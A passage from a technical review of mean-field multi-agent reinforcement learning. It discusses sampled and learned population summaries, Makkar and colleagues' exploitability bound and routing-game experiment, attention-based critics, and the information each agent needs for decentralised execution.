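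The paper states an error of order 1/√k for this method too, if rewards and transitions are Lipschitz. But one step of the proof is doubtful. It bounds the difference in value between the small training team and the full population by a multiple of the distance between the sample and the population. This bound is zero when the sample matches the population exactly, but a small team is still noisier at the next step, which can change its expected reward. In the earlier example of coin-tossing couriers with the reward 1 − |2x − 1|, the expected reward was 0.92 with 100 couriers and 0.992 with 10,000. The difference could be much larger in a system that amplifies random variation, such as the earlier six-state game.

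The method also values each action as if the neighbours will act in the most favourable way consistent with their observed states, but an agent cannot make them do so. When several joint actions are equally good, different agents may carry out parts of different ones.

### Learning which averages matter

Sampling reduces the number of agents to observe but keeps one share for each state. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, learn a shorter summary from data. They assume that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through

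m = Σ ν(s, a) f(s, a)

where ν(s, a) is the share of agents in state s taking action a, and f(s, a) is an unknown list of d numbers. If f gave each agent's position and its square, for example, m would contain the population's mean position and mean squared position. Training learns f together with models of the rewards and transitions.

Each past episode in the data contains one agent's path and rewards, along with the states and actions of K other agents sampled at every step. The average of f over these K agents estimates m. For every policy, the algorithm then subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the policy's return from an optimistic estimate of the return a deviating agent could get, and chooses the policy with the smallest difference.

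With D episodes and a horizon of H, the exploitability of the result is at most of order

√C × ( √(H³ℓ/D) + √(H³/K) )

plus any error left over from the optimisation. Here ℓ is a logarithm that grows with the number of candidate models, and C measures how well the data cover an equilibrium and the deviations from it. More episodes shrink only the first term. If each snapshot contains only 100 agents, the second stays ten times as large as with 10,000, even with unlimited episodes. The number of states does not appear explicitly.

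The guarantee requires the true model to be among a finite set of candidates, f to have bounded values, and rewards and transition probabilities to be Lipschitz in m. Every transition probability must be either zero or above a fixed minimum. The data must allow good estimates for some policy with low exploitability and for a strong response to it, but they don't have to cover every possible deviation.

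A summary that predicts the next step may still hold too little information for planning. Makkar and colleagues prove this with two populations that have the same summary m now but follow different policies, so their values of m differ at the next step. The same action therefore has a different value in each population. A planner needs the whole future path of m, and has to track the full distribution to calculate that path.

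The experiment is a one-step routing game. Shipments travel from five origins to five destinations through two layers of four intermediate nodes each, and each link becomes slower as more shipments use it. With 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each, the full distribution has 400 shares, but travel times depend only on the loads on 56 links.

The experiment compares averaging before a network with averaging after it. One model averages simple codes for the shipments' origins, destinations and routes, and then feeds the average to a network. It can't distinguish a population where origin 1 uses node 1 and origin 2 uses node 2 from one where the origins swap nodes, although the two populations load different links. The learned summary feeds each shipment to a network and then averages the outputs, which preserves the combinations of origin, destination and route.

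With 200,000 observations and 1,024 sampled shipments in each, the learned summary predicted rewards better than the simple average and led to policies with lower exploitability. It also beat a model of similar size that received all 400 shares, although that model had all the relevant information. Models that received the true link loads did best, and one that ignored the population did worst. The complete algorithm is computationally intractable, so this experiment tests only the learned summary. The game has only one step, so it also can't test how well the summary predicts transitions.

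### Critics that respect symmetry without a limit

The permutation-invariant critics described earlier use the same kind of network but apply it to the whole team instead of a sample, so they have no sampling error and don't need an infinite population. Makkar and colleagues' method requires more assumptions because it uses its average as an estimate for a much larger population.

Plain averages have trouble with rewards that depend on a single agent. If one of 1,000 couriers is close to a customer, that courier changes the average of any feature between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001. An *attention-based* critic uses a weighted average, and calculates the weights from the agents' own features:

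Σⱼ wⱼ φ(sⱼ), where wⱼ is proportional to exp(scoreⱼ)

The result still doesn't depend on the agents' order. If the nearby courier has a score of 10 and the others have 0, it gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 couriers but only 2% among a million, so scores learned with a small team may not work in a large one.

Attention also takes more computation when each agent needs its own weighted average, since 1,000 agents then require about a million scores. Neither kind of critic is needed during execution, but if a policy uses the same network, the agents must observe all of its inputs.

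### What each agent must know at execution

The table assumes 1,000 agents, four neighbours each and k = 50.

| Input to the policy, besides the agent's own observation | Reports per step | Execution is decentralised if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except perhaps the time | None | Always |
| The neighbours' average | 4,000, or none if agents can see their neighbours | Neighbours are within sensing or radio range |
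| A sample of k agents | 50,000 if every agent samples; 50 if only a global agent does | Agents can reach random others, or can observe the global agent |
| The whole distribution | 1,000, and one broadcast | Agents can observe or calculate it themselves |

Only the policies in the first row meet the strict definition of decentralised execution in every environment. They include the planner's precomputed timetable, which relies on a known starting distribution, and fixed local rules, which have to work for every population the agents may encounter.

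An agent can use its neighbours' average in decentralised execution if it naturally observes what is being averaged, as a robot does when it sees the headings of nearby robots. MF-Q uses the neighbours' previous actions, which are harder to see than their positions, so agents may need to share them through messages.

In the 2024 method where local agents also act, and in the graphon method, each agent draws its own sample and decides for itself. But sampling agents at random requires a network that connects agents even when they are far apart. Robots that can only sense their surroundings lack such a network, and their nearest neighbours are not a random sample of the fleet. In the alternating method, local agents only need to observe the global agent's state, but the system stops working as designed if the global agent fails.

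Decentralised execution can use the whole distribution if the agents can calculate it, either because there are no shared shocks or because they observe all of them. It can also do so if the environment displays the distribution to everyone, as a live traffic map does for drivers. Otherwise, the team depends on a central service to count the agents and send out the result at every step.
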